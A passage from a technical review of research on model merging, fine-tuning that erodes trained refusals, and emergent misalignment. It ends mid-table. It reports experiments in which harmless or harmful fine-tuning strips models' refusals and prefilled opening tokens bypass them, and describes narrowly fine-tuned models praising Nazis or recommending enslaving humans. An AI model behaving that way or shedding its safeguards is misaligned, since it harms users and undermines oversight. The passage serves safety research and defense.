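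In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) removed differences in neuron order and weight scale between networks. They found that flatter solutions then lay closer together, with lower error barriers between them. A path with a single bend also connected most pairs of solutions at nearly zero error, so a barrier on the straight line between two solutions doesn't mean they are isolated.

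*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends matching to the architecture that language models use. People who merge language models mostly avoid the need for matching by combining models that come from the same base model. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that merging methods largely assume a shared base, or at least compatible weight matrices.

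### Model soups

Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model start with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning is usually too short to rearrange them. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, with different learning rates and other settings, and averaged the resulting weights. They tried a uniform soup, which averages all the models, and a greedy soup, which starts with the best model and adds each of the others only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall.

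| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on five sets of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

The gain on ImageNet is small. The uniform soup still came within half a point of the best of the 72 models, even though no training run produced its weights. Averaging two models helped more when their changes from the base model were closer to perpendicular. A high learning rate can move a model into a different loss basin, and the greedy soup can leave such models out.

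This evidence suggests that related models share a loss basin. It doesn't show that all good networks lie in the same basin, and it covers only the directions between trained models.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat the change from fine-tuning as something to add or subtract. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's gives a task vector, τ, and a merged model is

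θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

where λ scales the total. With two task vectors and λ = ½, this is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models.

Ilharco and colleagues made task vectors for eight image tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs and reading house numbers. Models built from two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned for each task, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

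"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) from the original model cut the share to 0.8% and raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer changed neither number.

People apply the same arithmetic to personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes subtracting a trait's vector from a model to try to induce the opposite trait. It also describes adding a trait's vector to a role-playing model, for instance to make its portrayal of Beethoven more extroverted.

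### When differences interfere

Task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so adding one barely moves the weights in the direction of the other. Even so, many individual weights receive opposing changes. If one fine-tune raises a weight by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.02, adding both raises it by only 0.01, a third of the first change.

Several methods are meant to prevent this. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses the prevailing sign for each weight, and discards changes with the opposite sign. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

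These refinements don't reliably improve on plain task arithmetic. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged publicly available fine-tunes of four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A single fine-tune usually scored below its base model on 16 general benchmarks, by about 1.1 points on average. Merging all twelve fine-tunes of a model with plain task arithmetic scored 1.0 points above the base. TIES gained 0.1 points, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which reshape the combined change more aggressively, lost 2.4 and 5.4. Those two also moved the weights several times as far from the base as the other methods did. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these merges left the base model's basin, which is consistent with the results, but the evidence is only correlational.

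Two nearly perpendicular changes can still interfere. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B once to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and once to refuse jailbreaks. The cosine of the angle between the two changes was only 0.011. They then merged the models in equal parts:

| Model | Correct harm level | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts |
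|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE combined with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models kept the refusal behavior but lost the grading behavior. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the larger refusal training, which used about 29 times as much data as the grading training and changed each layer four to five times as much. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they retrained the refusing model on the same amount of data as the grading model, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly.

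The merged models also probably didn't lose the ability to recognize harm. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so a score near zero probably means the model isn't outputting a level at all. The two fine-tunes taught incompatible responses to a harmful prompt, because a merged model can't both grade the prompt and refuse it.

### Whether misalignment is inherited

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) reported that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. More recent results suggest that this depends on which models are merged and on the mixing weight.

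Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged LoRA adapters that cause emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. One adapter came from training on bad medical advice and another from training on risky financial advice. They merged the medical adapter either with the financial one or with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. Another language model then judged the answers to general questions. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained:

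| Model and partner | Partner's share: 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

(With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean the weighted average of the parents' rates. With a harmless one, it means the rate before merging.)

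The contrast follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose the two misaligned adapters share a change c and also have separate changes u₁ and u₂. Their average is c + ½(u₁ + u₂), so c keeps its full size. Averaging one of them with a harmless adapter, which lacks c, halves c.

Mixing a harmless adapter into the harmful one at a 40% share left only 5 to 10% of the misalignment, whereas a drop proportional to the mixing weight would have left 60%. One possible reason is that the base model's ordinary behavior has its own basin, a region of nearby weights that produce similar behavior, and shrinking the harmful change brings the weights back into it.

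Zhou and Rodolà instead emphasize direction. Keeping the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's changes preserved 74% of broad misalignment, while keeping a random half preserved 1%. But keeping a random half also halves the change along its original direction, as an equal merge does, unless the kept changes are enlarged to compensate. DARE enlarges the changes it keeps. When the harmless adapter made up 10% of the merge, DARE preserved 86% of the misalignment in Qwen, about the same as plain averaging (85%). TIES preserved 48%. The DARE result conflicts with a suggestion in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) that DARE's random dropping can limit the spread of misaligned behavior.

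The narrow harmful behavior survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. At a 40% share of the harmless adapter, the Qwen model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical answers, but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Someone who merges a suspect model with harmless ones and tests the result only with general questions could therefore approve a model that still gives dangerous medical advice.

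All of these merges used adapters, so merging whole models might give different results. The size of the partner adapter also matters. When the adapters were not scaled to equal size, a 10% share of one adapter trained for document retrieval removed both kinds of misalignment from the Llama model.

Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *BYOL* (2026) describes training Gemma-3 on languages with little available text, including Chichewa, and merging the result with the standard chat version. When the language specialist made up 60% of the merge, bias and toxicity scores stayed close to the chat model's, while the unmerged specialists scored worst. English performance was best with a 30% specialist share, and the average over both languages was best at 60%. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports similar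 safety gains for Llama 3 models specialized in medicine and finance, with little or no loss of expertise.

Merging seems much worse at creating abilities that neither parent has. Zhou and Rodolà also tested "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. An oracle trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time at extracting a secret word that the other model was hiding. Oracles trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. The best weighted combination of the two single-task weight changes reproduced only 37% of the joint oracle's change, measured by squared length. The rest was in directions in which neither parent had moved, so no weighted combination could reproduce it.

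## Fine-tuning that erodes trained refusals

Unlike merging, which can only combine changes made by earlier training, fine-tuning can produce new ones. It can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful, and even when it changes the weights much less than random noise that leaves refusals intact.

### Direction and distance

Fine-tuning can change behavior much more than random noise of the same size because gradient descent moves the weights in directions that affect behavior. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the model's n weights, of some behavior, such as how strongly the model tends to refuse a particular request. A small weight change of length L alters that behavior by L‖g‖ if it points along g, but typically by only about L‖g‖/√n if its direction is random.

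Fine-tuning on harmless data raises the probability of the answers in its dataset, without targeting g. But nearly all of those answers do what the user asked, and making a model more likely to answer harmless questions can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones. Even a small overlap with g could move the weights further along g than noise does. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves them only about 0.001 in that direction. If a tenth of the 0.071 that Chen and colleagues measured for their shortest fine-tuning run lay along g, that run would move the weights about seven times as far.

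### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass over popular instruction datasets that nobody had designed to be harmful. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst grade:

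| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. In every case, protection weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories.

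Fine-tuning also erodes refusals in newer open models. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters on Dolly and tested the models on 382 AdvBench requests. Harmful replies rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. They rose from 0% to 21.4% for the older Llama 2, so the newer models were no more robust. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even training on GSM8K's school math problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though less than training on harmful data did.

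The loss of refusals varies a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on GSM8K compromised Llama 2. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies only from 1.5% to 3.3%, while training it to summarize chats raised the rate to 23.4%. An early Gemma model with 7 billion weights started at 1.8% and stayed at or below 2.9% after fine-tuning on any of the paper's three harmless tasks.

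*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of fine-tunes of small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models in nine languages. Harmless data with similar content affected safety differently depending on the training and test languages. These effects were largely independent of changes in general ability, so testing only a fine-tuned model's general ability could easily miss them.

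The newer models with published rates here have at most 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. But people modify models of this kind most freely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four models with 1 to 2 billion weights.

### The basin along a fine-tuning direction

Chen and colleagues repeated their noise experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, but moved the weights in the directions of three fine-tunes. For each one, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and rescaled it to the length of a random noise vector. Comparing the resulting curves with the noise curves isolates the effect of direction.

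The first direction led to an official update, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which Chen and colleagues chose because they expected its training data to resemble the original model's. The basin for refusals looked about as wide along this direction as under noise. It was narrower and had a steeper edge along the direction from Alpaca. Refusals collapsed quickly along the direction from harmful data, while math, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under noise.

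Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as moving along "nearly worst-case directions". That description fits its effect on refusals but not on other skills, since every skill collapsed at once along the worst direction they found. A direction can badly damage one behavior while barely affecting the rest.

These curves cover one model and one example of each kind of training. They also extend to weight changes far larger than those real fine-tunes make. A change the size of noise with σ = 0.001 is more than a thousand times as large as the change from the shortest run measured. The official update may have done well partly because its developers trained or tested it for safety, not only because its data were familiar.

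Peng and colleagues saved copies of Llama 2 while fine-tuning it on harmful examples and plotted them on the model's safety landscape. Each pass over the data moved the weights farther from their starting point, until they left the basin. The final model complied with 95.4% of the 520 AdvBench requests. When they mixed in an equal number of safe examples, the weights stayed in the basin and the model complied with 0.2% of the requests.

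They conclude that refusals survive as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin, which is close to true by definition because the basin is the region where the model still refuses. Their more informative result is that adding safe examples kept the weights in the basin even with the harmful examples still present.

Peng and colleagues also suggest that VISAGE, their basin score, can predict a model's risk before fine-tuning. Llama 2 had a higher score than Vicuna and complied slightly less often after fine-tuning on each of three amounts of harmful data. The evidence is weak, because it covers only two models and the gaps were 1 to 4 points.

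### Wide in one direction, narrow in another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured the basin's width in chosen directions. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the "alignment direction", which includes the effect of safety training. They then compared how far each model could move along this direction and along a harmful fine-tuning direction before it became unsafe:

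| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.129 | 0.010 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.659 | 0.015 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.005 | 67 |

The basin is clearly narrower in some directions than others. Models tolerate large random moves, which are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so Yang and colleagues' claim that perpendicular moves rapidly compromise safety can't be true in general. The harmful direction must be sensitive for some reason other than being perpendicular.

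### The first few tokens

One proposed reason fine-tuning erodes refusals is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, which Qi, Panda and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. In their tests, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the predicted probabilities of chat models and their base models differed most at the first few tokens and much less later.

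A base model with no safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has started one. Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore produce good safety scores by changing little more than the opening words of replies, and a fine-tune that changes those words back can undo much of the effect.

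During training on harmful data, the loss and its gradient were largest at those first tokens, and their probabilities changed most. To test whether this causes the loss of refusals, Qi, Panda and colleagues made the opening harder to change. Their training method multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that token, p is the current one, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once the token has become 2.7 times as likely, w is 0.24 if β = 2 but still 0.95 if β = 0.1. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

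For Llama 2, which gave 1.5% harmful replies before fine-tuning, the results on harmless tasks were:

| Task | Harmful replies, ordinary training | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

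When the training data was harmful, the constraint cut the rate of harmful responses from 88.9% to 4.6%. This explanation has the most direct support of those proposed, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the refusals mostly survived. The constraint lowered scores slightly on two tasks and by more than 4 points in math.

Training before fine-tuning can also make refusals depend less on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When they began a reply with five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The retrained model also lost fewer refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar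 effect from training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 an average of 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

A model with shallow refusals may still detect harm later in a reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's activations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. This signal appears mainly when researchers insert the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and is much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. Refusals may therefore be shallow because detecting harm later in a reply doesn't reliably lead the model to stop.

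### A few important directions

Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the network, which further training easily overwrites. *SafeTune* (2026) summarizes research that places safety in a low-rank subspace, meaning relatively few independent directions in weight space. This would explain why random noise leaves refusals intact. The greater effect of training an identified "refusal circuit", described earlier, also supports this explanation.

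Useful learning may require changes to the safety directions. *SafeTune* cites a finding that no linear split separates safety updates from capability updates. If so, blocking every change to the safety directions will also block some of what the fine-tune is supposed to teach.

Yang and colleagues' defense, AsFT, offers a partial test. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · ‖the part of the update outside the alignment direction‖².

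Harmful replies fell as λ, the strength of the penalty on the part of the update outside the alignment direction, increased. Penalizing the part along that direction instead did not reduce them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that weights can move safely along the alignment direction but not away from it. But if only a small part of an ordinary update lies along that direction, the first penalty restrains nearly the whole update and the second restrains almost nothing. Some of the benefit could then come from making the whole update smaller. Lisa, an existing method that also limits how far training drifts, reduced harmful replies, though less than AsFT did. A cleaner comparison would penalize the update's total size, with the penalty tuned to shrink the update as much as AsFT does.

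### Elasticity

The third explanation is that models tend to spring back toward what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data and derive a rule for what happens when a small new dataset disturbs it:

(size of a dataset) × (shift away from that dataset) ≈ the same for every dataset.

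If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, a disturbance would shift the model about 1,000 times farther from the safety data than from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

The derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets together. Real training is sequential, and a network can fit its latest data at the expense of older data, regardless of how large each dataset is. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

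In their first experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, with gaps from 0.0002 to about 0.1. This is consistent with a pull back toward earlier checkpoints, but the earlier checkpoints' text might simply have been easier to predict.

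The second experiment trained models on positive examples (safe replies, or favorable film reviews) and then on negative ones. Models trained on more positive data performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining, which resembles the fragility of heavily pretrained models discussed earlier. But the negative data directly taught the opposite behavior, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models returned to an earlier state.

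Harmless fine-tuning is a better test of elasticity, and the evidence from it is mixed. Llama 2's compliance rate after learning to summarize chats was 23.4%, well below its base model's 68.6%, so any return was partial. Gemma's rate barely changed, although its base model was even more compliant. For harmful training, Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.0006 between the resulting weight change and the earlier alignment change. A reversal would give a cosine near −1, so this rules out a simple return to the pretrained weights. It doesn't rule out elasticity, because a model can recover an old behavior with new weights.

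Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning displaces safety without erasing it. They computed the loss on each of 330 harmful items before and after fine-tuning and found a correlation of 0.994 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.014 on Dolly. But the correlation would be 1 even if the loss on every harmful item fell by 2, which would make the model far more likely to produce all of them. Harmful replies did rise in this case, from 0% to almost 25%.

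### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and found that adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more hardly helped. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

AsFT reduces harmful replies more when some of the training data is harmful. Yang and colleagues trained four models to classify news stories, using data that included 10% harmful examples. On average, AsFT reduced the share of harmful replies from 43.1% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%. Llama 3 8B still gave harmful replies 15.2% of the time, and Qwen2's accuracy fell by 2.4 points. With entirely clean data, harmful replies were already rare. Llama 2 gave them 2.4% of the time after ordinary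 training and 1.6% with AsFT.

The method needs the weights of both the base model and the chat model. A version that works without the base model reduced Llama 2's average harmful rate from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the standard version reduced it to 3.2%.

Bach and colleagues instead repair a model after fine-tuning. They look for a change to the weights that raises the loss on harmful text but raises the loss on useful text by no more than about 0.1. To find it, they divide the gradient on harmful text by the curvature on useful text, which puts most of the change in directions that least affect the loss on useful text. For example, if the gradient is 1 along two directions whose curvatures are 100 and 1, the update moves the weights by 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second.

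| Model | Harmful replies after Dolly | After repair | Loss on Dolly | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 → 1.3 | 72.4% → 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 → 1.4 | 60.2% → 75.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.4% | 0% | 1.1 → 1.3 | 19.6% → 22.1% |

The repair also widened or deepened the safety basin, raising Qwen's VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1. But the restored refusals were still shallow. When a reply began with four non-refusing tokens, the repaired Llama 3.1 produced harmful text 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

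Widening the basin during pretraining might prevent this damage. Chen and colleagues found that training a GPT-2 model with noise reduced later forgetting. The model had 127 million weights, and with noise of σ = 0.01 it learned more slowly at first but mostly caught up. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it had forgotten less than models trained with SAM or a form of dropout. Chen and colleagues measured general language ability, so whether a wider basin would protect refusals in a large chat model remains untested.

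Refusals are a counterexample to their further claim that well-meant fine-tuning should do no more damage than noise, because such training is meant to improve the model. Noise with σ = 0.001 left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact, while fine-tuning the same model for one pass over the harmless Dolly data led it to answer about a quarter of harmful requests. The claim may still hold for general ability.

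## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

A model with weakened refusals complies with more harmful requests, while a model with emergent misalignment also gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Emergent misalignment is probably the clearest case of a small, directed weight change that alters something like a model's character.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. They asked the resulting model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended enslaving humans. Experts had failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey.

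Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. On eight questions, 20% of answers were misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight afterward because they showed interesting behavior. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

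The control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code for the same requests didn't produce broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. This second control is the most informative because the assistant's replies were identical and only the apparent intent behind them differed. Training on a dataset from earlier work on jailbreak-tuning didn't produce broad misalignment either, which suggests that emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals.

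Betley and colleagues later found the effect in base models too. It depended on who seemed to be writing the code. When the training template labeled the writer "assistant", 58.2% of the assistant's answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the label was "User_2". The corresponding rates after training on secure code were 2.6% and 1.6%.

### How small the change can be

In 2025, Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest version of the effect, replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that in these experiments a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. The effect also appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single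 weight matrix. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for medical, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports fine-tunes on 168 questions outside their training subjects.

A rank-1 adapter adds the product of two vectors to a matrix. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers, compared with 26 million entries in the matrix and 14 billion weights in the model.

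An adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but it doesn't show the relative size of the change. The rank-1 recipe that *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) took from this work, for example, multiplies the product of the two vectors by 256.

### Learning only the narrow lesson

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to produce such a model and found it surprisingly difficult:

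| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a penalty on change elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

Dilution failed because the two behaviors appeared and disappeared together. When a sixth of the data was bad advice, the model was still broadly misaligned, and with less than that it learned neither lesson well. The method that worked minimized

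loss on bad medical advice + λ · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a small λ, the model gave no misaligned general answers, but enlarging the trained change brought them back, so the penalty had only hidden the broad solution. With a larger λ, enlarging the change didn't cause broad misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues made matched pairs of narrow and general solutions. They did this with three kinds of add-on at the middle layer of a 48-layer model: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector, which is a constant vector added to the layer's output. They compared the pairs in three ways.

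The first was efficiency. They rescaled each add-on to a range of lengths and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a shorter vector.

The second was a noise test. They replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, so does x′, and the noise only turns x toward a random direction. At ε = 0.3, for example, x′ keeps 95% of the original component and points about 17 degrees away from it. At every noise level, and for all three add-ons, the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solution.

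Finally, they took narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters both moved to the general solution, and the model became broadly misaligned. (Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow, so the change can go either way.)

These results matter for copying errors because weight noise damages a narrowly trained bad habit sooner than a general disposition that produces the same habit. Further training on the same data also turns the narrow habit into the general disposition. If this holds for other behaviors, changes in a model's general character would outlast exceptions limited to one subject.

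These results warrant caution because Soligo and colleagues added noise only to the add-on and measured the loss on the training data, rather than how often the noisy models misbehaved. The noise was also proportional to the add-on's length, so the narrow solutions, which tended to be longer, may have received more noise in absolute terms. That would account for some of their faster decline. Rounding errors don't grow with the length of a fine-tuning update.

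In the merging experiments described earlier, bad medical advice survived dilution with harmless adapters better than broad misalignment did. This also seems to support the opposite conclusion, but those experiments shrank a single general solution and compared two of its behaviors. A model with a shrunken general solution may still give bad answers on the subject it was fine-tuned on after it has stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

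Ordinary changes to the training recipe don't seem to lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They found no run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on general questions, and the small differences between runs shrank as they tested more answers.

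### Why a condition might be costly

One proposed explanation is that a model following the rule "give bad advice, but only if the question is medical" can misjudge whether a question is medical. The standard training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so a confident mistake increases the loss far more than mild uncertainty does.

Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69. A narrow model gives the same probability when it recognizes a question as medical, but it fails to recognize 2% of the medical questions. It answers those like the original model, giving the bad tokens a probability of 0.001. The loss on each of those tokens is 6.9, which raises the average to 0.82. To match the general model's average loss, the narrow model would have to give the bad tokens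 a probability of about 0.57 on the questions it recognizes.

The assumed 2% is the weak point of this argument. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a cautious condition could treat every doubtful question as medical without making the model hostile in conversations about boredom. A related explanation is that training can change a model's manner in every context with fewer examples than it needs to teach the model when to change it. If all the training data is bad medical advice, a rule about when to change can't lower the loss, and any imprecision in the rule raises it.

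Models do learn to limit a behavior to certain contexts when the training data pairs it with those contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. Although the misbehavior depended on a fish-related cue, it still spread well beyond recipes.

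### Directions for character

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for what fine-tuning on bad advice had changed in GPT-4o's activations (its intermediate values). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had increased most after fine-tuning, and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activations.

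Ten features had the strongest effect. The top one, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others activate on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. The proposed explanation is that the model learns many characters from its initial training on general text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up their other habits.

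Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this with four open models of 7 to 27 billion weights. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for models fine-tuned on good advice on the same subjects. Strengthening one "jailbreak persona" feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. Features picked at random had almost no effect, but only a fifth of the features chosen for their apparent meaning had an effect.

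The most direct test of the persona explanation is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026), which extracted directions for character from the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, including code. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

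Nadaf then removed the shared directions during fine-tuning on bad advice. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − Σₖ (h · uₖ) uₖ.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
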